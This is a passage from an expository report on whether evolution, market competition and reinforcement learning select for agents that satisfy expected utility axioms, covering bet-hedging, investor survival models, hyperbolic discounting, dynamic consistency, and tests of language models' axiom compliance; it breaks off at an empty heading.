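The usual reply is that nothing here departs from expected utility theory, because selection still maximizes the expected logarithm of offspring number. In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, Sinn (2003) offers a proof that agents who maximize the expected logarithm will almost certainly displace all others. Okasha replies that utility can be equated with the logarithm of offspring number only when all risk is shared.

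Types A and B show why. Being A, being B and tossing a coin to choose between them are the same lottery for an individual, since each gives it an even chance of 4 or 0.25 offspring. An individual that cares about the logarithm of its own offspring number, or any other function of that number, is therefore indifferent between them. The mixture has an advantage only if we average over the relatives alive in the same year before taking the logarithm.

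The reply does work for the lineage. Suppose an outcome is the factor by which the lineage multiplies in a year. Producing half of each type then gives 2.125 for certain, while producing only A gives an even chance of 4 or 0.25. The even split is therefore a third option, not a mixture of the other two. A mixture would be a single coin toss that made the whole lineage A or B, and it would be exactly as good as either, as independence requires. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, likewise says that the principle of maximizing long-run growth applies to a population, not an individual.

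Another approach restores expected utility for the individual. Okasha reports Curry's 2001 argument that an individual should count its offspring relative to the population average. In a population of pure A, a B individual has 16 times the average number in dry years and a sixteenth of it in wet ones. Its expected number is about 8 times the average, so being B is better. In an evenly mixed population, the expected number for both types equals the average. The individual therefore prefers whichever type is rarer and is indifferent when the two are equally common. It never strictly prefers to toss the coin, so it satisfies independence.

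The same calculation casts doubt on Cooper's description of the dark rabbits as altruists who accept worse prospects for the good of the population. Dark rabbits leave 1.5 offspring on average, and white rabbits leave 2. But dark rabbits do well in the snowless winters, when the population grows less and each offspring is a larger share of the next generation. If each rabbit's offspring are divided by the population average for that winter, the expected result is the same for both colours.

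Relative numbers affect an individual's success, so even a strict rule about redescription should allow them. But Okasha thinks it would be very hard for evolution to produce animals that care about them, because each animal would have to track how all the others were doing. He therefore expects evolved creatures to violate expected utility theory. A coin-flipping gene produces the same result without this tracking.

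Okasha also cites experiments by Kagel, Battalio and Green in which rats violated independence in much the same way as people do, and suggests a common evolutionary origin. Bet-hedging may not be that origin, because a gamble in a laboratory cage affects one rat's food and not the whole population's, and Robson's theorem predicts that selection favours expected utility for risks of that kind. The rats' choices would fit the bet-hedging account only if they treated the experimenter's gambles as risks shared by the whole population, like bad weather.

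## Investors who compete for wealth

An investor's wealth multiplies from one period to the next, much as a lineage does, so investors whose wealth grows even slightly faster eventually own almost everything. According to the market selection hypothesis, investors who decide badly lose wealth to those who decide well, and prices come to reflect the judgement of the investors who remain.

Economists first made this argument about firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, begin with Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning led to them. Alchian claimed that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further and concluded that economists may assume firms maximize profits, because those that don't will tend to lose resources.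 In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors. Cootner argued that people who forecast prices better than average would accumulate wealth, and their trades would then pull prices towards true values.

The argument can fail even for firms. Blume and Easley report Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more in reserve have some chance of lasting forever.

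### Rational bets that are too large

Lawrence Blume and David Easley published a formal analysis of selection among investors in 1992. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they found that if all investors save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the investors with the most accurate predictions don't necessarily win.

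Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a correct bet pays double. One investor knows this and maximizes expected utility, where utility is the square root of consumption. This investor's best plan is to put 69 per cent of each period's savings on heads and the rest on tails. A second investor has no opinion about the coin and puts 55 per cent on heads out of habit. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the first investor's bets add about 0.1 per cent per toss to long-run growth, and the second investor's add 1.5 per cent. After 100 typical tosses, the expected utility maximizer has a quarter as much wealth as the second investor.

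Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't protect an investor who bets too much. A logarithmic investor would put 60 per cent on heads and gain 2 per cent per toss.

### Patience and accuracy

Later models let investors choose how much to save, which changes the result. Sandroni, and Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which investors can buy, for each possible event, a security that pays off if that event occurs. In these markets, long-run survival depends on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, but not on attitude to risk.

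Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two traits in a survival index. For investor i it is

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ p(x) · log [p(x)/pᵢ(x)],

where βᵢ is the investor's discount factor, p(x) is the true probability of event x, and pᵢ(x) is the probability that the investor gives it. The discount factor is the value of a unit of utility next period compared with one now, so patient investors have a higher βᵢ. The sum is the relative entropy, which is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. An investor whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, meaning that their consumption goes to zero.

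The result rests on several assumptions besides complete markets:

- Every investor maximizes the expected sum of discounted utilities. Extra consumption is worth less the more the investor has, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- The total supply of goods stays between two fixed positive limits.
- Every investor gives some probability to each event that can occur.
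- In the simplest version, the events of different periods are independent, with fixed probabilities, and investors believe this.

To see why attitude to risk drops out, compare two investors i and j. Let u′ be marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. When both trade as they wish in complete markets,

u′ᵢ(cᵢ) / u′ⱼ(cⱼ) = k · (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ · Pⱼ/Pᵢ,

where k is a constant, t is the number of periods, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities that the investors gave in advance to everything that has happened. If they are equally patient and j is more accurate, the right side grows without limit. Goods are limited, so j's marginal utility can't fall to zero. So i's must grow without limit, which happens only if i's consumption goes to zero. The shape of the utility functions affects how quickly this happens, but not whether it does.

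The bettor with square-root utility can make up for large bets by saving more. If both investors choose how much to save and have a discount factor of 0.98, this bettor does best to save 99.9 per cent of wealth each period, while a logarithmic investor saves 98 per cent. The extra saving almost exactly offsets the loss from betting too much, and both investors' wealth stays roughly level.

This balance depends on the second assumption. In an economy that grows without limit, investors who are more willing to let their consumption rise over time save more and can outlast investors with more accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley point out that the same would happen in an economy with no risk, so calling it an effect of risk attitude is misleading.

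### One wrong belief

Suppose Ann and Ben both have logarithmic utility, the same discount factor and the same initial wealth. They trade two securities, one that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads and one that pays a dollar if it lands tails. The coin is fair, as Ann believes, but Ben thinks it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each divides their savings between the securities in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails. The price of the heads security is the average of their probabilities of heads, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents.

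Heads multiplies Ben's savings by 0.6/0.55 and Ann's by 0.5/0.55, so it multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ann's by 1.2. Tails multiplies his relative wealth by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These factors don't depend on the price. One head and one tail together multiply Ben's relative wealth by 0.96, so after 50 of each he has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 per cent, of what Ann has. The relative entropy gives the same answer, since it is ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 per toss. Over 100 tosses that comes to 2.04, and e to the power −2.04 is 0.13.

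Ben could still be ahead by luck after 100 tosses. He would need at least 56 heads, which has a probability of about 14 per cent. After 1,000 tosses, his chance of being ahead is less than one in a thousand. Selection against small errors is much slower. If Ben believed in a 51 per cent chance of heads, his relative wealth would take about 3,500 tosses to halve.

Blume and Easley show that the investors' shares of wealth in this example change exactly as the probabilities of two competing hypotheses would under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. But the price can't settle at a probability that no investor believes. If Ann thought the chance of heads was 40 per cent and Ben still thought it was 60, their errors would be equally large and neither investor's share of wealth would vanish. The price would keep returning close to 40 cents and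 close to 60, and would never settle at 50.

Patience can also outweigh accuracy. If Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.97, her index is −0.0513 and his is −0.0509. Ann's share of the wealth goes to zero, although she is right about the coin, and the price of the heads security goes to 60 cents.

### When investors can't bet against an error

Ann profits from Ben's mistake because she can trade against it. Blume and Easley constructed a market where such trades are impossible. Two equally patient investors can save only by buying a single asset, which returns two units for every unit invested. One knows the return, and the other always expects three units. With the utility function they share, expecting a higher return makes them save more, so the optimist keeps saving more than the accurate investor. Over ten periods, the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls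 from one half to less than 2 per cent.

In a similar example, an added security pays off in only one of the two events the investors disagree about. The accurate investor can use it to bet against the optimist, and the optimist vanishes. So in incomplete markets, a mistake can help an investor survive if it leads to more saving. But Sandroni found that even incomplete markets favour investors with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility.

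### Investors who dislike unknown odds

Every investor in these models either maximizes expected utility or follows a fixed rule. To learn whether competition for wealth selects for the independence axiom, we need models with investors who violate it.

Suppose an investor thinks a coin's chance of landing heads is between 40 and 60 per cent, and judges every bet by its worst case. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each have a worst-case chance of winning of 40 per cent. But if the investor tosses a separate, fair coin to choose between the bets, the chance of winning is 50 per cent whatever the true odds. The investor therefore prefers tossing the fair coin to taking either bet directly, which violates independence, extended here to gambles with unknown odds. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

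Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, placed ambiguity-averse investors in complete markets with expected utility maximizers who have correct beliefs. The outcome depends on whether the economy has aggregate risk, meaning that the total supply of goods varies with events. Without aggregate risk, ambiguity-averse investors can hold a portfolio that pays the same whatever happens. They survive if the truth lies within their range of beliefs, but they do not affect prices.

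Ambiguity-averse investors vanish from a market with aggregate risk, whether they avoid the risk or accept some of it. If they avoid it, the other investors have to bear it, earn a premium for doing so, and gradually take over the market. If they accept some of it, they act on wrong beliefs. For example, an investor whose portfolio pays more on heads will treat the chance of heads as 40 per cent, because that is the worst case. If the coin is fair, the investor loses 0.020 per toss through this error, exactly as much as Ben loses through his.

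Considering only the worst case is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion. *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015) studies a milder form. Its investors know which probability distributions are possible and how likely each is. They calculate their expected utility y under each distribution, apply a function φ(y) that rises more and more slowly, and average the results. They therefore dislike their expected utility differing between distributions. Nobody can observe which distribution is in force, so no security's payoff can depend on it, which makes the market incomplete.

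These investors act like expected utility maximizers with distorted beliefs and a changed discount factor. Suppose two distributions are equally likely, one with a 40 per cent chance of a good year and the other with a 60 per cent chance. An investor with φ(y) = √y expects a future utility of 25 under the first and 36 under the second. The slope of φ is 1/10 at 25 and 1/12 at 36, so the investor gives the distributions weights of 6/11 and 5/11, and acts as if the chance of a good year were 49.1 per cent instead of 50. This error lowers the investor's survival index by about 0.0002 per period. But the formula also raises the investor's effective discount factor by 0.83 per cent, and the extra saving adds 0.0083 to the index.

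In general, whether this happens depends on φ. Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, gives the exact condition for investors whose aversion to ambiguity decreases as their prospects improve. Their prudence, −φ‴/φ″, must be at least twice their ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′. For φ(y) = √y, prudence is 1.5/y and twice the aversion is 1/y, so the condition holds. If uncertainty about the distribution persists and the economy has aggregate risk, these investors drive out equally patient expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs.

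Investors whose ambiguity aversion stays constant or increases don't get this benefit, and they survive only where there is no aggregate risk. If everyone can eventually learn the distribution, ambiguity-averse investors with correct beliefs survive but have no lasting effect on prices.

### Complete markets that reward optimists

Accurate investors may lose even when markets are complete. In ordinary discounted expected utility, a single number usually describes both how much an investor dislikes risk and how much the investor dislikes uneven consumption over time. Recursive preferences separate these two traits. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied complete markets with two groups of investors who had the same recursive preferences but different beliefs. The less accurate group could survive or take over.

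QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture, derives a general condition from this model. Let γ be risk aversion and 1/ρ the willingness to move consumption between periods. Both groups can survive only if γ is greater than ρ. If γ equals ρ, the preferences reduce to ordinary discounted expected utility, and the more accurate group wins.

Suppose γ is 10, 1/ρ is 1.5 and the economy's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 per cent. QuantEcon's formulas then imply that investors who overestimate growth by 0.2 percentage points drive out investors who estimate it correctly. Optimists hold more of the risky asset, so they earn more of the premium for bearing risk, and they save more because they expect high returns. If they overestimate growth by a full point, both groups survive. The larger error moves prices further from the truth when optimists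 own most of the wealth, which makes betting against them more profitable. Investors who underestimate growth by either amount vanish.

These investors needn't violate independence when they compare gambles that resolve at the same time. Unlike agents in the standard theory, they care when they learn the outcome, and they prefer to learn it early when γ is greater than ρ. Both groups have this preference, so the model can't show whether competition for wealth selects for or against it.

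Other changes to preferences affect survival less or reduce it. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the hypothesis for complete markets whose investors form consumption habits. Beker cites a result by David Easley and Liyan Yang that loss-averse investors can't survive among investors with recursive preferences who aren't loss-averse. For incomplete markets, Rieger's *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2018) finds numerically that investors with incorrect expectations survive when lenders require collateral.

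### Selection for saving, selection of preferences

An expected utility maximizer who believed in a 40 per cent chance of heads would lose wealth as fast as the ambiguity-averse investor who acts on that belief. An expected utility maximizer who was patient enough could save as much as Guerdjikova and Sciubba's investors. In Sober's terms, there is selection for saving and profitable bets, which results in selection of whatever preferences lead to them. Violating independence can help or harm an investor, depending on how it changes saving and betting. Complete markets make accurate beliefs more valuable because they allow bets against every error, but they don't separately reward investors for satisfying independence.

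Selection by wealth can't distinguish investors who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule from those who don't. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones matches Bayesian revision of some initial belief. An investor who forecasts by superstition therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with strange initial beliefs, and loses wealth only if those forecasts are bad.

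In the models that give investors preferences, every investor can rank any two consumption plans, so completeness and transitivity don't vary among investors. In a real market, brokers' fees could use up the wealth of an investor who traded shares in a circle, much as an exploiter would, but not the wealth of one who bought shares and held them.

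## An agent whose plans change as time passes

Each investor in the survival models discounts the future at a constant rate, so a plan that looks best today still looks best next year unless something unexpected happens. People often choose differently. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said 2018) describes a pattern that the psychologist George Ainslie found in the early 1980s. Many people would prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but would not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. The second choice is the first one delayed by three months. If their attitude to delay stays the same, people who plan to wait for the $100 will want the $50 once the three months are over.

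Hyperbolic discounting is the usual description of this pattern. Value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. In a simple version, the agent divides each amount by one plus the delay in days. Suppose it can have 10 units on one day or 15 the day after:

| Days until the 10 units | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/7 = 2.14 | 15 |
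| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Either |
| 0 | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |

An agent that discounts at a constant rate never changes its mind in this way. If each day's delay multiplies value by 0.8, the 15 units are always worth 1.2 times as much as the 10. If the factor is 0.6, they are always worth 0.9 times as much.

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that a person is prone to such reversals if they discount at a rate that isn't constant and measure delays from the time of each new decision (Prelec 2004). If our agent kept measuring delays from the original day, then on day 5 it would still value the payments at 10/6 and 15/7, so it would wait.

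### Three ways to handle a change of mind

Suppose the agent has a ticket for 10 units on day 5. On day 0, an exploiter offers to swap it for a ticket for 15 units on day 6, for a fee of 0.4. The agent values the improvement at 0.48, so it accepts. On day 5, the exploiter offers 10 units immediately in exchange for the new ticket and a fee of 2. The agent values the ticket at 7.5 and would have 8 units left after the fee, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 10 units it would have had anyway, minus 2.4 in fees. The exploiter has its ticket back and can repeat the scheme with the next payment the agent is due to receive.

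An agent that falls for this is naive: it picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. Strotz contrasted this with an agent, which later writers called sophisticated, that predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will follow. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute agent, which picks the best plan and carries it out even when it would then prefer something else. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews all three and illustrates them with an example by the economist Peter Hammond. A person's first choice is to try an addictive drug and stop in time, their second is never to try it, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

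| Agent | The exploiter's two offers | The drug |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts both, pays 2.4 and gets 10 | Starts and becomes an addict |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the first, pays nothing and gets 10 | Never starts |
| Resolute | Accepts only the first, pays 0.4 and gets 15 | Starts and stops in time |

A different scheme works on the sophisticated agent. Suppose it already has the ticket for 15 units, and the exploiter threatens to return on day 5 and offer 10 units in exchange for the ticket and a fee of 2. The agent knows that it will accept and be left with 8 units on day 5, which are worth 1.33 today. The ticket is worth 2.14 today, so the agent will pay up to 0.8 for a promise that the exploiter will stay away. A resolute agent would keep the ticket without paying anything, by refusing the offer when it came. Where exploiters can run both schemes, selection therefore favours resolute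 agents over the other two kinds, as long as resolve is possible, which the addict's case gives some reason to doubt.

Without exploiters, the reversal itself may do no harm. The naive agent ends up with 10 units instead of 15, but so does the agent with a constant discount factor of 0.6, which never changes its plan. A process that selects for the total amount collected favours agents patient enough to wait for the 15, whether or not they are consistent. Changing plans does additional harm only when the agent has already spent resources on the abandoned plan, for instance by buying equipment that it never uses.

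### Would evolution remove the reversal?

Evolution might produce hyperbolic discounting because delayed rewards can disappear. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a reward that faces a constant risk of being lost, called the hazard rate. If the agent knows the rate λ, the reward survives for t days with probability e^(−λt), so the agent should discount at a constant rate. If it doesn't know the rate, it should average over the possibilities. When the probability of each rate falls off exponentially around an average of k, the result is exactly hyperbolic:

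∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. With k equal to 1 per day, this is our agent's rule.

But an agent that reasons this way doesn't reverse its choice. If both payments are still on offer on day 5, the agent has learned that the hazard is probably low. By Bayes' rule, its estimate of the average rate falls from 1 per day to 1/6. A payment one day away is now worth 6/7 of its full amount, so the 15 units are worth 12.86 and the agent waits for them as planned. If it gets a new offer of 10 now or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because it has learned nothing yet about the new hazard. Its choices across separate offers therefore resemble those of Ainslie's subjects, but they differ because its information about each hazard differs, and its plans are consistent.

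Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), make this criticism of Sozou's model as an explanation of reversals. They add that the model instead predicts an agent that becomes more determined to wait as the date approaches. That is slightly too strong for the two payments here, because the 15 units are worth 9/7 as much as the 10 on both days. The agent does become more patient about a delay of one day from the present, which it discounts by half on day 0 but by only a seventh on day 5.

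Under Sozou's assumptions, selection would even act against a true reversal. An animal that used the hyperbolic rule but never updated it would take the 10 units on day 5 and lose 2.86 on average. This pressure exists only if animals often reconsider old choices, because an animal that updates and one that doesn't will behave identically if every choice is new.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own model does produce reversals. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush while waiting for the fruit to ripen. Fruit sometimes ripens early, and crows may eat it before the blackbird does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the raspberries are worth 10 and will be ripe by tomorrow, while the blackberries are worth 15 and will be ripe by the day after. Each crop has a 20 per cent chance of ripening today, and the blackberries have another 20 per cent chance of ripening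 tomorrow. Each night, there is an even chance that crows strip both bushes.

| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 15 = 6.75 |
| Tomorrow, if both crops are still there | 10 | 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 15 = 9.375 |

The bird starts at the blackberries and moves to the raspberries the next day. By then it has learned that the blackberries didn't ripen on the first day, and much of their value came from the chance that they would. Even if other animals eat any raspberries that ripen while the bird is away, a bird that makes this switch averages 6.95, compared with 6.75 for one that stays at the blackberries. A bird that planned ahead would plan to switch, so the reversal isn't inconsistent.

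Inconsistency appears in unusual situations. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can see how big a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not the chance that it will come early. Evolution therefore gives the animal urges that suit the typical chance. In a laboratory where food always arrives on schedule, the animal learns nothing by waiting, but it still feels the urge to switch.

Dasgupta and Maskin compare this account with experiments on pigeons from the 1970s. A pigeon chose between a small, early portion of food and a large, late one, and could change its choice later. It could also peck a third key that prevented it from switching. Few pigeons used the third key much in the early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the large portion to the small one. These pigeons seem to have kept the urge to switch and learned to prevent themselves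 from acting on it, as a sophisticated agent would. Dasgupta and Maskin find it puzzling that evolution hasn't supplied a way to turn the urge off. They suggest that this may be too difficult physiologically, or that learning to commit may be good enough. If the second suggestion is right, selection for consistent preferences has been weaker because learning to commit was an easier solution.

Robson and Samuelson (2009) show in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that if each individual faces separate risks, evolution selects for a constant discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. For example, in a population that grows by 1 per cent a year and loses 2 per cent of its adults, postponing a birth by a year is worthwhile only if it leads to about 3 per cent more offspring. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Robson and Samuelson object that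 the models of Sozou and of Dasgupta and Maskin treat consumption as equally valuable whenever it comes, apart from the risk of losing it. In a growing population, early offspring count for more even without any risk.

If bad winters or epidemics affect everyone's survival at once, the discount rate is higher. Robson and Samuelson think this could explain why some studies find that people discount by 12 to 20 per cent a year, although yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers are only about 1 to 4 per cent and the human population hardly grew over most of its history. If the shocks also affect some ages more than others, the discount rate can change with age. The rate falls with age under conditions that Robson and Samuelson consider plausible, but it rises in a variant where infants' survival depends on their parents' ages.

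A discount rate that falls with age can look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a 20-year-old discounts by half between the ages of 20 and 21, but only by a fifth between 25 and 26. They take 10 units now over 15 next year, but plan to choose 15 units at 26 over 10 at 25. When they reach 25, they still discount the next year by a fifth, so they wait as planned. Their choices are consistent and don't depend on new information. Their discount rate depends on their age rather than on how far away the reward is, so they lack one of the two conditions that Strotz identified.

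In all of these models, a true reversal gives an animal no advantage under the conditions in which the animal evolved. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the reversal is a by-product of selection for switching when switching is advantageous.

### When the risk changes instead of the delay

An agent that violates independence can also abandon its plans, even if it doesn't discount the future at all. Consider again the person who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but not once a one-in-three chance of nothing is mixed into both. This person draws a ball from an urn that holds one orange ball and two white ones. If it is orange, they get nothing. If it is white, they choose between $1 million and a coin toss for $3 million. The weighting rule from the start of this report, w(p) = p/(3−2p), gives these scores:

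| Time of comparison | Take the million | Toss the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Two-in-three chance of $1 million: 0.40 | One-in-three chance of $3 million: 0.43 |
| After a white ball | $1 million for sure: 1 | One-in-two chance of $3 million: 0.75 |

The person plans to toss the coin if they draw a white ball, but after drawing one, they want the million instead. Their plan already accounted for the information the draw gave them, so this change is a failure of dynamic consistency.

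Howard Raiffa made this argument in 1968 with the gambles of the Allais paradox. In Lotito's retelling, a person draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. A white ball leads to a choice between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. An orange ball pays $1 million in one version and nothing in another. People with the usual Allais preferences plan to take the sure million in the first version and the gamble in the second. But the choice after a white ball is the same in both versions, so whichever option they then prefer, they will abandon one of the two plans.

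*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, describes how an exploiter can profit. Before the draw, the exploiter charges the agent a small fee to replace the safe option with the risky one. If the choice then arises, the exploiter charges another fee to change it back. In our example, a naive agent pays both fees two times out of three and ends up with the million it was already entitled to. The rest of the time, the ball is orange, so the choice doesn't arise and the agent pays only the first fee.

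### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), Hammond derived independence from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. One condition, which he called consequentialism, is that if two trees offer the same consequences, the agent's choices must lead to the same consequences in both. Another is that the agent treats the part of the tree still ahead as a decision problem of its own.

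Suppose an agent chooses L over M when those are its only options. Now suppose the same choice comes after a chance event, so that the agent reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets N. If the agent considers only what can still happen, it will again choose L, so its behaviour in the whole decision tree leads to pL + (1−p)N. A single choice between pL + (1−p)N and pM + (1−p)N offers the same consequences. By consequentialism, the agent must choose pL + (1−p)N there too, as independence requires.

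Hammond's theorem also yields completeness and transitivity, and it yields all of expected utility theory if small changes in probability never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable. The theorem further requires that the agent's rule cover every possible finite tree, according to an AI model's summary of Hammond's paper posted by Grilo (2026) as *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. No selection process tests agents on every tree, so even agents that always look only ahead might still violate the axioms in ways that their environment never exposes.

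Many writers restate Hammond's conditions as requiring an agent to follow its plans and look only ahead. An agent that violates independence can then still follow its plans if it doesn't look only ahead. The economist Mark Machina defended this possibility in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). As Lotito explains, Machina argued that a risk the agent has already borne isn't irrelevant just because it is over. After drawing a white ball, the person in our example can still take into account the one-in-three chance they faced of getting nothing. They then compare 0.43 with 0.40, as they did before the draw, and toss the coin.

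Lotito treats Machina's agent as substantially the same as McClennen's resolute one. At the later choice, the resolute agent wants the million and tosses the coin anyway, while Machina's agent prefers to toss the coin because of the risk it has borne. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects both kinds of reasoning by appealing to Decision-Tree Separability, the principle it also uses against agents that remember refused options. But both agents keep their money, and a selection process that acts on behaviour can't favour one over the other.

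### What happens when a process scores whole policies

Exploiters at the urn select against agents that change their minds after a white ball is drawn. An agent that keeps its plan pays at most the first fee, for a change it wants, and refuses to pay the second. It loses nothing by its own standards, but it still violates independence, because it would take the sure million if there were no urn. Selection by exploiters can therefore make agents carry out their plans without making them satisfy independence.

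Training AI systems by reinforcement learning adds a pressure that doesn't depend on exploiters. The algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its reward, usually the average total reward. Suppose the reward is the number of millions won. Before the draw, the plan to toss the coin averages 1 and the plan to take the million averages 0.67. After a white ball, the averages are 1.5 and 1. The difference before the draw is always two thirds of the difference after it, so the plan with the higher average before the draw still has the higher average after a white ball. The same training also favours the coin toss when there is no urn, where taking the sure million averages 0.5 less.

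Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore selects against this violation of independence, as long as both choices occur in training, because the violation lowers the average reward. It would do so even if the agent never changed a plan.

A designer who worries about bad outcomes may instead score a policy by the whole distribution of its results. Suppose the score uses the weights w(p), and training includes both the urn and the direct choice. The best policy takes the million in the direct choice, scoring 1, and at the urn it tosses the coin after a white ball, scoring 0.43. This policy violates independence. An agent that planned to toss the coin but took the million after a white ball would score only 0.40 at the urn. If the designer scored the later choice on its own, starting from the white ball, training would teach the agent to take the million.

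To follow the best policy, the agent must know whether it has been through the draw. Without a memory or some visible sign of the urn, it has to do the same thing in both situations. Always taking the million scores 1.40 in total, and always tossing the coin scores 1.18, so training favours taking the million. These choices satisfy independence, but only because the agent can't tell the situations apart.

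Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount rewards by a constant factor per step, which gives an agent no reason to reverse its plans. If a designer used hyperbolic weights but measured every delay from the start of the episode, the 15 units on day 6 would still add 2.14 to the score and the 10 on day 5 would add 1.67, so training would teach the agent to wait. If delays were measured from the current step instead, training would teach it to take the 10.

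These calculations assume that training finds the best available policy, which it often doesn't. The DReST agents described earlier provide some experimental evidence, because their reward depends on a whole series of runs. On average, they earn more reward by tossing a coin between two equally good run lengths than by always choosing the same one. Preferring the coin toss violates independence if each run counts as a separate outcome, and the gridworld agents learned to choose in roughly this way. As with organisms that hedge their bets, the violation disappears if we count the whole series as one outcome.

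The DReST agents couldn't abandon a plan partway through a series because every run looked the same to them. An experiment to test whether agents keep to their plans would need agents that remember the draw, a score that depends on the whole distribution of results, and a comparison with agents whose later choices are scored separately.

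## Language models tested one axiom at a time

Large language models are agents shaped by training, first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither kind of training directly rewards a model for satisfying the axioms, so if a model does satisfy one, its coherence is a by-product. Researchers can test whether a model satisfies an axiom by giving it far more choices than they could give a jay or a fruit fly.

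### A set of questions for each axiom

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses separate questions for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In its examples, a model compares two options and may answer A, B or Indifferent.

- Completeness: the model gets each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. One question offers $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model fails if its choice changes with the order, or if it calls the options incomparable.
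- Transitivity: the model compares each pair from a set of three options. In one set, it can tell a lie that saves a life, stay silent and let the person die, or tell the truth with the same result.
- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five, and the model should switch to the gamble only once.
- Independence: the model chooses between two lotteries, and then between the same two after the researchers mix a third lottery into both.

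Models that reasoned in writing before answering complied with the axioms more often. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, can answer with or without this reasoning. If the same model complies more often when it reasons, the improvement comes from the reasoning it does while answering, and the dispositions it acquired in training may be less consistent with the axioms than its reasoned answers are.

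The independence questions include an instruction to maximize monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction will rank lotteries by their average payoff, and that ranking satisfies independence. The questions therefore test whether the model can follow the instruction and do the arithmetic. They don't show what it would choose without the instruction.

The example Tak and colleagues give is also too easy a test of independence. It takes a choice between $30 and $20 and mixes a 33 per cent chance of $10 into both options. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the $30, with or without the mixing. So will the agent with the weights w(p) = p/(3−2p), even though it violates independence when it compares a sure million with a gamble. To detect that violation, a question would have to offer a choice between a sure amount and a chance of a larger one, without specifying the goal.

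Another of their experiments comes closer to this. Models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 per cent chance of winning, without being given a goal. With reasoning enabled, the smaller Qwen3 model switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. The weights it gave to probabilities were close to the probabilities themselves, as independence requires. This is better evidence for independence than the answers to the independence questions, though it covers only simple gambles.

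Most of the models also strongly preferred to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture. This resembles the dislike of unknown odds that makes some investors violate independence. But in the printed example the bet pays only on red, so a model that expected slightly fewer red balls in the unknown urn would make the same choice. The researchers would also need to offer a bet on black to tell the two explanations apart.

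### Does coherence grow with scale?

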